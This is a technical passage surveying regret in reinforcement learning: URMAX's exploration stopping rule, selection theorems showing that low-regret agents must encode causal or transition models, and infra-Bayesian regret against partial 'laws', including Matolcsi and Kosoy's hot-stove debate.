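URMAX extends an earlier method, RMAX, which assumes that any action it hasn't tried often enough will bring the highest possible reward. This optimism makes the agent try everything. URMAX adds a rule for when to stop exploring. The chance that every attempt so far has missed an existing action is at most e^(−s), where s is the sum of the discovery probabilities up to that point. The agent stops exploring in a state once s is large enough to make this chance acceptably small.

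The time this takes varies greatly with how fast D falls. The table gives the number of attempts after which the rule guarantees at most a 1 in 80 or 1 in 8,000 chance of having missed an action.

| Chance of success at attempt t | Attempts for 1 in 80 | Attempts for 1 in 8,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 439 | 899 |
| 1/(t + 1) | 121 | about 12,200 |
| 1/((t + 1) ln(t + 1)) | about 5 × 10¹⁵ | more than 10¹⁵⁰⁰ |
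| 1/(t + 1)² | never | never |

Halpern and colleagues prove that these differences are not an artefact of their algorithm. In the third case no algorithm can avoid the explosion, and they advise human engineers to design a robot's actions themselves when discovery is this slow. But they are optimistic about many practical problems. For example, a helicopter learning to fly has a large but finite number of control combinations once its controls are divided into steps. Random testing then has a constant chance of success, and learning takes a manageable time.

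These results count in favour of regret as a measure, because regret compares the agent with the best policy in the actual environment, even if that policy uses actions the agent doesn't know. If r₁ is 1 and r₂ is 2, an agent that never finds the second action has a regret of 1,000 after 1,000 steps. Its regret would be zero if it were compared only with policies built from the actions it knows.

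The model assumes that looking for new actions is safe, since exploring never changes the state. It also requires the agent to know D, in effect how hard it is to find an action it has never thought of. Suppose the true chance of success is a constant 0.01, but the agent believes it is 1/(t + 1). The agent will end its first search after 121 attempts, believing that the chance it has missed an action is at most 1 in 80, when the actual chance is about 30 per cent.

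## Whether low regret shows that an agent understands its environment

A policy can have low regret in every listed environment and still behave absurdly in an unlisted one. This would be less worrying if low regret required an accurate model of the environment, because an agent with such a model could work out what to do in situations nobody had tested. Selection theorems are results showing that an agent must have some internal structure if it performs well enough.

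As Richens and colleagues point out, the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970, shows only that a certain kind of ideal controller must act deterministically. A controller that does the same thing in every state would meet that condition, so the theorem doesn't show that every good controller contains a model of what it controls, although people often cite it for that claim. The newer theorems start from regret bounds and prove much more.

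### A causal model from known changes

Richens and Everitt describe an environment as a causal network, a set of variables with arrows running from causes to effects. Each variable's probability distribution depends on its direct causes. The agent sees some of the variables, makes one decision, and receives a reward. Under their regret bound, the agent loses at most δ after any local intervention or mixture of local interventions.

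The intuition given in the post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* is that an agent that keeps its reward high despite all these disturbances must know how the reward depends on its direct causes, what affects those causes, and so on back through the network.

This example shows how an agent's choices can reveal a causal probability. A doctor must decide whether to treat patients without examining them, and gets a reward of 1 for treating a sick patient or leaving a healthy one alone, and 0 otherwise. An observer wants to know the probability p that exposure to a chemical leads to a disease, but can only ask what the doctor would do. If a leak exposed everyone, the doctor would treat, so p is at least 1/2. The observer then asks what the doctor would do if a perfect vaccine protected a share q of the patients and the leak exposed the rest. The probability of disease is now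 (1 − q)p, and the doctor should stop treating when it falls below 1/2. If the doctor switches at q = 0.375, then p = 0.5/0.625 = 0.8.

The observer can repeat the questions for patients whom nobody exposed. If the answer is again 0.8, the chemical doesn't cause the disease, even if the two usually occur together. With a regret of up to 0.1, the doctor may switch at any probability of disease between 0.45 and 0.55, so a switch at q = 0.375 shows only that p is between 0.72 and 0.88.

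Richens and Everitt use such switching points to reconstruct the whole network. If the agent is optimal after every change, its choices reveal every causal link and every probability among the variables that influence the reward, including variables the agent never sees. If its regret is at most δ, its choices reveal an approximate model, which may miss weak causal links. When δ is small, the model's errors grow in proportion to δ.

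The theorem assumes that the agent knows what has changed in each case. This doesn't weaken the result, because an agent that can adapt without this information can also adapt with it, by ignoring it. Any knowledge needed to adapt with the information is therefore also needed to adapt without it.

Other assumptions are more restrictive. The agent's decision can't affect the parts of the environment that matter for the reward, which is reasonable for a forecast but not for a robot that moves things around. The agent has to cope with changes to all the relevant variables, and the list of variables is fixed. The theorem also excludes some finely balanced environments. For example, a variable that affects only the spread of the reward, not its average, has no effect on the agent's choices.

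An agent could learn from medical records exactly how often exposure and disease occur together and still not know which causes which. Without further assumptions, it can't find out from more records of the same kind, so the theorem implies that training on them can't produce an agent with low regret after every change.

Richens and Everitt also prove a converse, that someone with an accurate causal model can work out low-regret policies for other rewards that depend on the same variables, and for a wider class of changes, without new data. In this setting, then, an agent with low regret over one set of changes has the knowledge needed for situations outside that set.

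Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, removed the restriction on what the agent's decision can affect. They proved that agents able to adapt to distribution shifts must have learned the causal model even when their actions change the environment, as most actions do. *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of a self-driving car, which affects traffic flow and how other people drive.

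Ceriscioli and Mohan extract the model with an algorithm that consults an oracle for optimal policies, which provides more information than a regret bound. They also identify conditions under which one robust agent provides enough information to derive the best policies for other agents in the same environment, and they apply their results to sequences of decisions in which the agent sees only part of the state.

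### Bets on a transition probability

Richens and colleagues vary the goal instead. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can always see which state it is in, and that it can get from any state to any other. A model of such an environment consists of transition probabilities, each the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

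A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals the agent has to achieve in sequence. For a cleaning robot, reaching the kitchen has depth 1, while cleaning the kitchen, then the living room, then returning to the charger has depth 3. The agent's normalised regret must be at most δ for every goal up to depth n.

The proof uses either-or goals that make the agent bet on a transition probability. Suppose a door opens with probability 0.7 when a robot pushes it. The robot has to push the door ten times, returning to it after each attempt. It succeeds if it starts with one action and the door opens at most r times, or if it starts with another action and the door opens more than r times. Since the robot can't influence how often the door opens, its first action is a bet on whether that will be more than r times.

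| r | Chance of at most r openings | Chance of more than r openings | Best bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | More than r |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | More than r |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | At most r |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | At most r |

If an observer asks about every r from 0 to 10, an optimal robot will switch bets at r = 7, which suggests a probability of about 0.7. If δ is 0.5, the robot needs only half the best achievable chance of success, so it may bet either way at r = 6 and r = 7. It still has to bet correctly at 5 and 8, so it must switch at 6, 7 or 8.

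Doing this for every transition gives an estimate P̂ of each probability, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The table gives this bound for a transition with P = 0.5.

| Depth n | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

Greater goal depth can make up for poor performance. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on every goal up to depth 1,000 must encode the probabilities about as accurately as one that comes within 10 per cent of the best at depth 100.

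An agent with shallow goals may need to know very little about its environment. If it must achieve a goal immediately after its first action, it only has to know which action is most likely to work. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal for every goal of this kind without its choices revealing anything about the size of the probabilities.

The bound is also weak for rare events. For a transition with a probability of 1 in 1,000, the bound at n = 100 and δ = 0.1 is about 0.005, nearly five times the probability. The agent may therefore not know whether the event is impossible or happens once in 200 attempts.

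The proof needs only n either-or goals for each transition. In principle, low regret on these goals gives enough information to pursue any goal in the same environment, including goals nobody tested. This is the best support the theorems offer for inferring good behaviour in new situations from low regret. The information can still be too rough for a long plan. A robot that estimates its chance of opening the door at 0.775 instead of 0.7 will calculate an 8 per cent chance of opening it ten times in a row, when the true figure is 3 per cent.

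Richens and colleagues tested their method on agents that broke its main assumption. They trained the agents on random trajectories through an environment with 20 states and five actions, using longer trajectories for some agents than for others. At every depth, each agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about the agent's model. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. The method seemed to work because the agents' average regret was low.

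### Having a model and using it

These theorems show that an observer could calculate the transition probabilities from the agent's policy. They don't show that the agent calculates them, and Richens and colleagues say that their result concerns the existence of a model, not its use in planning. An observer could extract an accurate model even from a lookup table that covered only the tested goals.

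Like the policies in the earlier counterexamples, even an agent that plans can act badly after some long pattern of observations that its environment almost never produces. Such a flaw would barely change its regret on the tested goals, and it wouldn't change the opening bets from which the observer extracts the model. An accurate model in the policy therefore makes good behaviour in new situations possible but doesn't guarantee it.

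It is safer to reason in the other direction, that if nobody can learn how some part of the world works, no agent can be guaranteed low regret on deep goals there. Richens and colleagues conclude that agents in such domains will have to learn as they go.

### When only average regret is low

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) gives a theorem that applies to agents that fail some goals completely. The theorem requires only that regret is low on average over a set of either-or goals, and it holds even if the agent chooses its bets at random.

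Suppose the better of two opposite bets wins with probability 1/2 + m, and the agent chooses the worse one with probability w. Its normalised regret is then

w × 4m/(1 + 2m).

When m is large, low regret forces w to be small. When m is close to zero, the bet is nearly a coin flip, and a wrong choice costs almost nothing and reveals almost nothing. Nayebi's proof therefore separates the bets at some margin γ between 0 and 1/2. If the average normalised regret is at most δ̄ and each goal involves n attempts at a transition, then

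average |P̂ − P| ≤ t/√n + δ̄/c + a term of order 1/n,

where t = √((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)) and c = 4γ/(1 + 2γ).

For γ = 0.25, t is 1.73 and c is 0.67. With n = 100 and an average regret of 0.05, the first term is 0.173 and the second is 0.075, so the average error is at most about 0.25, leaving aside the smaller last term. More attempts reduce only the first term. Because c is always below 1, the bound can't fall below the average regret, however deep the goals are. Under the worst-case theorem, by contrast, any δ below 1 gives an accurate model if the goals are deep enough.

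An average error of 0.25 is large for transition probabilities. In an environment with 20 states, the probabilities of moving to each possible next state add up to 1, so they average 0.05. Setting every transition probability to zero would therefore give an average error of only 0.05.

Even an agent that knows nothing about its environment can meet the regret requirement. Suppose each action in this environment has only one possible outcome. An agent that moves at random and always bets that a transition will happen at most k times will be right about the 19 states that never follow and almost always wrong about the one that does. With n = 100, its average regret over all the goals is just under 0.05.

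The theorem still holds here, because this agent's average error is well within the bound. But the example shows that a low average can mean little when most of the tests are easy. In an environment with many states, average regret must be far below one divided by the number of states to be good evidence of a model, unless the tester chooses goals that are harder to get right by default.

Nayebi also shows that even perfect knowledge of the transition probabilities doesn't settle *counterfactual* questions, which ask what would have happened if the agent had acted differently on a particular occasion. Suppose half of all patients recover with a drug and half recover without it. The drug might make no difference to anyone, or it might cure half the patients and harm the other half. The transition probabilities are the same in both cases, so no amount of success at the tested goals would tell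 the agent whether a patient who recovered with the drug would have recovered without it. (In a fully deterministic environment the problem disappears.)

### When the agent can't see the whole state

Richens and colleagues left open what an agent must know if it sees only part of its environment. Nayebi answers this for predictions of what the agent will observe. Each test specifies a sequence of actions, and the agent bets on whether a given event will appear in the observations that follow. Suppose that in half of the tests one outcome has a probability of at least 75 per cent. If the agent's average regret is 0.05, the probability that it bets on the less likely outcome in those tests is at most 15 per cent on average.

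Such bets show which outcome the agent thinks more likely, but not by how much, since an agent will make the same bet whether it thinks the outcome is 60 or 90 per cent likely. To estimate the agent's probability, the tester can offer a choice between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, and vary that chance. With ten lotteries and an average regret of 0.005, the typical error in the estimate is at most about 0.11. With an average regret of 0.05, the limit is 0.32, which makes the estimate hardly informative.

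The agent's memory has to distinguish histories that call for opposite bets. If it stores two such histories identically, the agent will bet the same way after both and lose at least one of the bets. Suppose that in 30 per cent of a test's cases, the agent's memory has merged a pair of histories, and the odds on a bet are 75 per cent one way after the first history and 75 per cent the other way after the second. The agent's average regret is then at least 0.1. Nayebi uses the same argument to show that agents facing several shifting regimes must keep track of which one they are in. Nayebi also likens the variables that do this to primitives of emotion, but the theorem doesn't depend on that comparison.

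In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) still requires the bound to hold for every goal, and extends the original theorem to agents that randomise, provided δ is below 1/2. An agent that flips a coin on every either-or goal always achieves at least half the best success rate, so we could learn nothing from a looser bound. With 100 attempts, P = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the error is at most about 0.08. That is much tighter than Nayebi's 0.25, but the theorem doesn't cover an agent that fails even one of the relevant goals completely.

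Cifuentes proves that the same bound holds when the agent can't see the state, even if all states look identical to it. This result is weaker than it seems because the goals refer to the true states and have no time limit, so an agent that moves at random will eventually make every attempt the goal requires. It only needs to know which opening bet is better. Cifuentes acknowledges that if the goals referred to what the agent observes, an agent to which every state looked the same could be optimal without knowing any of the transition probabilities. Nayebi's version is more relevant to real agents because its tests concern things the agent can observe.

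Simpler goals can also be used to estimate the probability of success, P, at least for agents that don't randomise. Cifuentes asks the agent to choose between a run of successes and a run of failures. If an optimal agent prefers two successes in a row to a single failure, P² must be at least 1 − P, so P is at least 0.618. Varying the lengths of the two runs narrows P down further, and the error shrinks faster than in the original theorem, roughly in proportion to (log n)/n.

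### Between one goal and every goal

How much of a model an agent needs depends heavily on how many goals it can achieve. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) study a policy that is optimal for a single reward function, the opposite extreme from a general agent. The policy picks one of m actions in each of n states, so there are mⁿ possible policies. If every possible set of transition probabilities is equally likely beforehand, then by symmetry each policy is optimal in an equal share of environments. Learning which policy is optimal therefore provides exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment.

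With 20 states and five actions, specifying one action for each state takes about 46 bits. A full model of the same environment has 1,900 independent probabilities. Low or even zero regret on one task is therefore weak evidence that an agent understands its environment. The strong theorems depend on the range of goals.

In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that no realistic agent has the full range. They prove that, for any δ below 1, a deterministic, memoryless policy that is not optimal violates the bound on some sufficiently deep goal. Such violations can arise because small shortfalls compound. If an agent achieves 99 per cent of the best possible success rate on one task, its chance of succeeding at all of 100 independent repetitions is 37 per cent of the best possible, and for 500 repetitions it is less than 1 per cent.

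The lay summary of *World Models in Pieces* says this result shows that uniform reliability over all possible goals is impossible in complex environments. That is a little broader than the proof, which doesn't cover agents with memory, although most goals with several stages call for memory. The result also doesn't contradict Richens and colleagues, who fix the maximum depth in advance. An agent can satisfy their bound at depth 100 and violate it at depth 500. Still, the result is a good reason not to expect one δ to describe an agent's performance at every depth.

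Lu and colleagues propose checking an agent's knowledge one transition at a time, using goals whose best achievable success rate depends only on that transition. If the agent's bets fit the true probability closely enough, the method certifies the transition. In their example with goals of depth 100, the error bound was 0.67 percentage points, compared with 5.31 under the earlier theorem. The tester needs to know the true probability, or have a good estimate of it, before starting, so the method can show which parts of a known environment an agent understands but not how an unknown environment works.

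In a maze with 625 states, Lu and colleagues placed a key and a door at certified transitions and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification. The agent consistently fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route. When its task was to write on the paper, it behaved erratically and often got stuck in loops. This shows that certification can find where an agent's model is good. But these agents planned their routes with an explicit model built from random walks, so the experiment does not test whether agents without an explicit model develop one.

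They also prove that watching an agent fail doesn't reveal what it believes. If an agent misses the required success rate on a set of goals, one can construct a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour would have met that rate. An observer who sees only the behaviour therefore can't tell whether the agent failed because its model was wrong or because it planned badly.

### Agents that must work out where they are

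An agent that succeeds at every goal in one environment may fail when the environment changes. Richens and colleagues describe a state with two variables that change together, one of which causes the other. For example, a thermometer's reading follows the temperature of a room. The transition probabilities don't show which variable is the cause, so an agent could plan perfectly in the undisturbed room without knowing what would happen if someone tampered with the thermometer. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than achieving new goals.

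Richens and Everitt's agents have this knowledge, but they also know what has changed. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that are not told this and must infer from experience which of several environments they are in. Suppose two environments share a state that any good policy must pass through, and the right action there is different in each. An agent whose regret is low enough in both must have different memory contents when it reaches that state, or it would act the same way in both.

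This holds for any kind of memory, but it guarantees only that the agent can tell the environments apart. To recover the transition probabilities from memory, Yamin and colleagues also assume that the memory already contains enough to predict the value of each action for a rich set of test goals. That comes close to assuming the conclusion and is a much stronger condition than low regret on the original goals.

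They tested these ideas in ForkWorld, a corridor that ends in a fork, with a goal at the end of either the upper or the lower arm. In half of the environments, the actions for moving up and down are swapped. The agent knows its goal but not whether the actions are swapped, and it can find out only by trying one of the two actions.

| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No memory | 19% |
| Remembers the last few steps | 88% |
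| Recurrent network, sees states | 75% |
| Recurrent network, sees states and past actions | 78% |
| No memory, but knows whether actions are swapped | 100% |
| Recurrent network that knows whether actions are swapped | 78% |

Guessing would succeed half the time. The agent without memory did worse because it often stayed at the fork until time ran out. The recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next, did no better when they were given the information about whether the actions were swapped, so their remaining failures probably came more from training than from difficulty identifying the environment.

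Yamin and colleagues then tried to predict the type of environment from the agents' internal states. When the agents first reached the fork, the predictions were no better than chance, because nothing in the corridor indicates the type. When the agents returned to the fork after trying an arm, the predictions were correct at least 97 per cent of the time for the agents with memory and 50 per cent for the agent without. Trying the wrong arm did little harm in ForkWorld, since the agent could turn back.

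### New goals, new dynamics and new variables

The theorems differ in the kinds of novelty for which low regret guarantees the relevant knowledge.

| Result | New goals | New dynamics | New variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richens and Everitt; Ceriscioli and Mohan | Yes, if they depend on the same variables | Yes, if the agent knows what changed | No |
| Richens and colleagues; Cifuentes | Yes, in the same environment | No | No |
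| Nayebi | Only as far as the tested predictions bear on them | Only regimes included in the tests | No |
| Lu and colleagues | Only if they rely on certified transitions | No | No |
| Yamin and colleagues | Only with the added assumption about memory | Yes, within the set of environments, without being told | No |
| Harwood and colleagues | No | No | No |

"Yes" in this table means that the agent's policy or memory contains the necessary information, as accurately as the regret bound and the depth of the goals allow. It does not imply that the agent would use that information.

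The last column is the same throughout because every theorem fixes the states, actions and variables in advance. Richens and Everitt say that a change in the set of variables is not naturally an intervention, so their regret bound doesn't cover it. Nayebi points out more generally that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must draw distinctions that the goals never test. For example, a bird could have low regret on every goal that involves levers and seeds and still not know about the hatch in its cage.

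## Whether regret can be extended to environments the agent cannot model

Infra-Bayesianism is an attempt to prove useful regret bounds even when the true environment isn't in the agent's hypothesis class, by letting each hypothesis describe only part of the environment. The researcher Vanessa Kosoy, who developed it with Alexander Appel, described it in a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, as a mathematical framework for handling such unrealisable environments in reinforcement learning.

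The idea goes back to work on prediction by Kosoy (2017), who studied a forecaster who suspects that the data obey one or more partial rules (*Forecasting using incomplete models*). This setting lies between the two usual assumptions, that the true process belongs to a known set and that it could be anything.

### Laws and regret against a law

A partial description of this kind is called a law. For example, a law might require that observation 1 has a probability between 17 and 31 per cent after action X, and that observations 2 and 3 are equally likely after action Y. Within those limits, the probabilities can change from step to step and depend on everything that has happened so far.

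The agent does not assign probabilities to the possibilities that a law leaves open (Knightian uncertainty) and prepares for the worst of them. If observation 1 causes a very large loss, the agent should choose X, because observation 1 then has a probability of at most 31 per cent, whereas after Y it could occur every time.

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) illustrates this attitude with the Ellsberg paradox. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. A bet pays $100 if the ball drawn is the chosen colour. People usually value a bet on the second urn less, whichever colour they choose. No single probability explains this, because if p is the probability of drawing red, the bets on red and black are worth 100p and 100(1 − p) dollars, which can't both be less than the $50 a bet on the first urn is worth. But someone who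 allows any p between 0.4 and 0.6 and values each bet by its worst case will value both at $40.

Formally, a law has a set of hidden states and, for each state and action, a closed, convex set of probability distributions over the next state. (A convex set contains every mixture of its members. Including the mixtures doesn't change the worst case, because a mixture is never worse than the worst of its parts.) Infra-Bayesians imagine an adversary called Murphy, who knows the agent's policy and picks a distribution from the set at every step to maximize the agent's total loss.

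This literature usually counts losses instead of rewards. Let L^π_e(T) be the expected total loss of policy π in environment e over T steps. The worst-case loss of π under a law Λ is

L^π_Λ(T) = max L^π_e(T), taken over every environment e that satisfies Λ,

and its regret against the law is

R_Λ(π) = L^π_Λ(T) − min_{π′} L^{π′}_Λ(T).

If a law describes an environment completely, this is ordinary total regret. For any other law, the comparison policy is chosen with much less information than the omniscient agent has in the ordinary definition, because the choice is based on the law alone, without knowing which of the permitted environments is real.

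In the earlier example, policy A earns 10 in one environment and 2 in the other, while policy B earns 5 in both. If a law permits both environments and there are no other policies, the most that any policy can guarantee is 5. Against this law, B has a regret of 0 and A has a regret of 3, although A has the lower ordinary worst-case regret. Minimising regret against a single known law is therefore the same as maximin. Kosoy calls this a weaker notion of regret and accepts the weakness in order to assume less about the environment.

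Regret matters because the agent doesn't know which laws hold, and an environment usually satisfies several. Appel and Kosoy point out in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) that an agent with low regret against every law in its class will do at least about as well as the best guarantee of any true law. If one true law guarantees a reward of 0.4 per step and another guarantees 0.6, the agent must earn at least about 0.6 per step.

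### Learning which laws hold

A class of laws is *learnable* if there are policies π_T, one for each horizon T, such that

R_Λ(π_T) / T → 0 as T grows, for every law Λ in the class.

The usual definition discounts the future and lets the discount factor approach 1, which plays the same role as a growing horizon. Traps can make a class unlearnable, as in the ordinary theory.

The simplest laws are infra-bandits, in which the permitted probabilities depend only on the action just taken. Every class of infra-bandits is learnable, and Matolcsi (2023), in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, gives a short proof for countable classes. In the proof, the agent usually takes the action with the lowest average loss so far, but keeps trying the others less and less often.

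Let c be the lowest expected loss per step that some action a* can guarantee under the true law, whatever Murphy does. After enough trials, the average loss from a* will almost certainly be at most slightly above c. The agent prefers another action only while that action's average loss is lower than a*'s. The agent's overall average loss therefore can't stay above c, apart from the shrinking extra loss from its experiments.

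Murphy can try to mislead the agent by making a bad action look good for a while. Suppose a law guarantees that lever 1 releases seeds with probability 0.4 but does not constrain lever 2. Murphy lets lever 2 release seeds on 90 of the first 100 pulls and never again. Ignoring experiments, a bird that follows the rule above will keep pulling lever 2 until its average falls to 0.4, which takes 225 pulls. By then it has had 90 helpings, the same number lever 1 would have given it on average, so it has lost nothing relative to the law's guarantee. An omniscient bird would have switched after 100 pulls and had about 140 helpings, so the ordinary regret is 50.

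Matolcsi also reports a broader theorem by Kosoy, which covers laws with finitely many hidden states, provided the agent can get from any state to any other no matter what Murphy does.

An agent can also give each law a prior probability and minimise the average of its worst-case losses under the laws, weighted by those probabilities. This is the Bayesian part of infra-Bayesianism. The agent assumes the worst only about what each law leaves open. If a countable class of laws is learnable, such an agent learns every law to which it gave a positive probability.

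### Excluding a failure with a partial description

Laws easily handle the first of the earlier counterexamples, in which a policy took the bad action for as long as the observations alternated, even though the observations had no effect on the reward. Suppose the class includes the law that permits anything. A policy that always takes the good action loses nothing under this law, while the flawed policy loses 1 at every step if Murphy makes the observations alternate. The flawed policy's regret against this law over T steps is therefore T, so an agent with sublinear regret can't have this flaw. The same argument rules out the square-free failure and any other failure that depends only on a pattern in the observations.

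The problem returns when the observations themselves affect the agent's loss. Suppose that each observation of 1 adds a loss of 10 and the bad action adds a loss of 1. Murphy then does the most harm by producing a 1 at every step, for a loss of 10 per step. Alternating observations would cause an average loss of only 6, with 5 from the observations and 1 from the bad action. The flaw therefore hardly affects the policy's worst case. Matolcsi shows that the policy's regret is low against every infra-bandit, so switching from environments to laws doesn't remove the failure by itself.

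More detailed laws can remove it. The earlier square-free sequence has a 0 at every multiple of a square such as 4, 9 or 25. A machine with 36 states can't produce the whole sequence, but it can track the partial rule that every fourth and every ninth observation is 0. Matolcsi considers the law that contains this rule and leaves all other observations open.

In a run of 1,000 steps, Murphy can produce a 1 at the 666 steps that are not multiples of 4 or 9, so a policy that always takes the good action loses at most 6,660. Another policy takes the bad action for as long as the observations match the square-free sequence. There are 608 square-free numbers up to 1,000, so if Murphy produces that sequence, this policy loses 6,080 from the observations and 1,000 from its own actions, or 7,080 in total. Its regret against the law is at least 420, and this regret grows in proportion to the horizon.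 An agent with sublinear regret against the law therefore can't have this flaw, even though the law doesn't constrain observation 25, for example.

This improves on the ordinary theory, where the agent's class had to contain the exact sequence. But the law must still be detailed enough. If it fixed only every fourth observation, Murphy could cause a loss of 7,500 by producing a 1 at all the other steps, and would have no reason to produce the square-free sequence.

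The detail required also depends on the stakes. If the loss for each 1 were 100 instead of 10, the law about fourth and ninth observations would no longer be enough, because Murphy would have to give up about 5.9 per step to make the agent lose 1. A law of the same kind would have to fix the observations at multiples of the squares of the first seven primes, from 4 up to 289. That pattern repeats only after about 260 billion steps, so a machine needs about that many states to track it.

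Laws don't remove the Morse-code problem either, since a prior can give more weight to laws under which Murphy must keep such promises. Matolcsi thinks a prior that gives more weight to simple laws might prevent the problem, but adds that a simplicity prior might also prevent it in the ordinary theory.

### The hot stove

Kosoy's framework should allow an agent to learn that a hot stove burns without understanding the weather. Matolcsi objects that the regret bound doesn't guarantee this. In his example, an agent has learned that the stove always burns its hand. It's raining and the agent has just stubbed its toe, which is what it expects in a world that Murphy controls. Then the rain stops, and the agent suspects a trick to make it touch the stove. When it also finds a coin in its pocket, its good luck outweighs the harm of a burn, so a trick no longer makes sense. None of the agent's laws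 fits what is happening, and the regret bound doesn't rule out touching the stove.

Suppose a burn adds 1 to the agent's loss and everything else adds between 0 and 10 per step. The agent's only true law fixes what the stove does and leaves the rest open, so the best guarantee is a loss of at most 10 per step. If the rest of the world adds only 3 per step, an agent that burns itself at every step loses 4 per step, which is well within the guarantee. A policy could even touch the stove whenever its total loss was at least 1 below the most that Murphy could have caused by then. Its worst-case loss would still be 10 per step, so its regret against the law would be zero.

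Matolcsi admits that the story is somewhat unfair, because the problem arises only when no law in the class explains enough of the good luck. One proposed repair is to add laws under which the stove always burns and everything else gives an average loss of at most c per step, for many values of c. With c = 3, the best guarantee in the example becomes a loss of 3 per step. An agent that keeps touching the stove loses 4 per step, so its regret is 1 per step.

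He doubts this works because he sees no good way to specify the averaging period. A law could use a fixed period, for example by requiring at least one good step in every 100. But suppose there are 10 good steps, then 10 bad ones, then 100 of each, then 1,000 of each, and so on. The average loss from these events never exceeds half the maximum, yet every law with a fixed period eventually turns out false. The agent is then left with only the law about the stove.

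The other option is to average over the agent's whole life. A law that did so would have to mention the horizon or the discount factor, which the definition of learnability doesn't allow. A law under which the stove burns the agent T/2 times and then turns everything to gold shows why. The agent can test this law only by spending half its life touching the stove. That time is wasted if the law is false, but not trying means missing a fortune if it is true. A law that set the number of burns at 1,000 wouldn't cause this problem, since an agent with a long enough life could test it in a small fraction of that life.

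Kosoy replied in the comments on Matolcsi's post that an agent that touches the stove is exploring, which any learner must do. Kosoy thought the example makes exploration look foolish because we already know the answer. Scientists who played with chemicals may have looked foolish too, but their experiments led to fertilisers and medicines. Matolcsi answered that his agent has already burned its hand many times, and that it is strange for a change in the weather to remove the guarantee that the agent will leave the stove alone.

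Kosoy then agreed that the regret bound doesn't rule out touching the stove, but argued that natural algorithms would avoid it anyway. A typical one picks a hypothesis that fits the observations and follows the best policy for it. Provided that policy is sensible, the agent would touch the stove only if some plausible hypothesis made that worthwhile. This seems right, but the argument relies on how the agent works, not on its low regret.

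Kosoy also proposed a stronger condition meant to exclude the behaviour, requiring policies to be *robustly optimal*. Such policies are limits of the policies that are best when a little random noise affects what happens. The noise sometimes produces good luck that Murphy didn't choose, so a policy that responds to good luck by harming itself does slightly worse.

Kosoy soon withdrew the proposal. Two laws can both be true when one is a more detailed version of the other, and in general no single policy is optimal for both. Suppose an unpleasant observation carries a loss of 1 and a pleasant one carries none, and the agent can choose between an action with no loss and one with a loss of 0.1. If the law allows any observation, the only robustly optimal policy is to always take the action with no loss. But a more detailed law might make the other action bring about pleasant observations, and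 then taking it could be the best policy. Kosoy tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich enough prior may have to touch the stove now and then, because it can never completely rule out some hidden benefit.

### Regret bounds for classes of laws

Learnability doesn't tell us how fast regret grows. Appel and Kosoy prove bounds on this for a broad class of problems. In each of T rounds, the agent takes an action and receives an observation, from which it calculates a reward between 0 and 1. A law assigns every action a convex set of probability distributions, and nature may choose from the set adversarially, taking account of everything that has happened so far. If f(a) is the lowest expected reward that the law permits for action a, the agent's regret against the law is

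max over permitted environments of [ T × maxₐ f(a) − expected total reward ].

This setting resembles a bandit problem, and it also includes episodic reinforcement learning if an "action" is a policy for a whole episode and an "observation" is everything that happens during it.

Research on adversarial environments usually compares the agent with the best action in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy avoid this comparison because earlier work found decision processes in which this regret must grow exponentially with episode length. For example, suppose an opponent secretly rewards just one sequence of 20 yes-or-no choices. The best policy in hindsight uses that sequence, but the agent would have to search through about a million possibilities to find it. If the law also permits an opponent who never gives a reward, the most reward the agent can guarantee is zero, so it has no regret against the law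 when it fails to find the sequence.

The algorithm has one part that predicts and another that chooses actions. The predictor works like a betting market, with one bettor for each law. A bettor makes money if its law is true and the market's odds are inconsistent with it. The odds keep the bettors' total wealth constant, so no bettor can keep winning forever, which limits the market's total error. With 1,000 laws, there is a 99 per cent probability that the squared errors sum to at most about 12, however long the run is.

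Another bettor makes money when the market is too optimistic. Laws alone don't prevent such optimism. If a true law implies that an action's expected reward is at least 0.7, a prediction of 0.9 is consistent with that law, even if the expected reward is always 0.8. An agent that trusted the prediction could neglect better actions.

The other part of the algorithm balances earning a reward now against learning which laws are true. Appel and Kosoy measure the difficulty of doing so with a *decision-estimation coefficient*, adapted from ordinary learning theory. Roughly, dec(ε) is the reward per round that an agent may have to give up because it can't yet distinguish some laws from its current beliefs, where ε is the size of difference it can't detect. The bound is

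regret ≤ 2T × dec(ε) + α + 2Tδ, with ε = √(β/T).

Here β limits the predictor's total squared error, α limits its optimism, and δ is the probability that either limit fails. If dec(ε) shrinks in proportion to ε and β stays fixed, the first term grows as √T. The bound isn't tight, but together with a matching negative result it determines which classes allow regret to grow as T raised to a power below 1 when the predictor is good enough.

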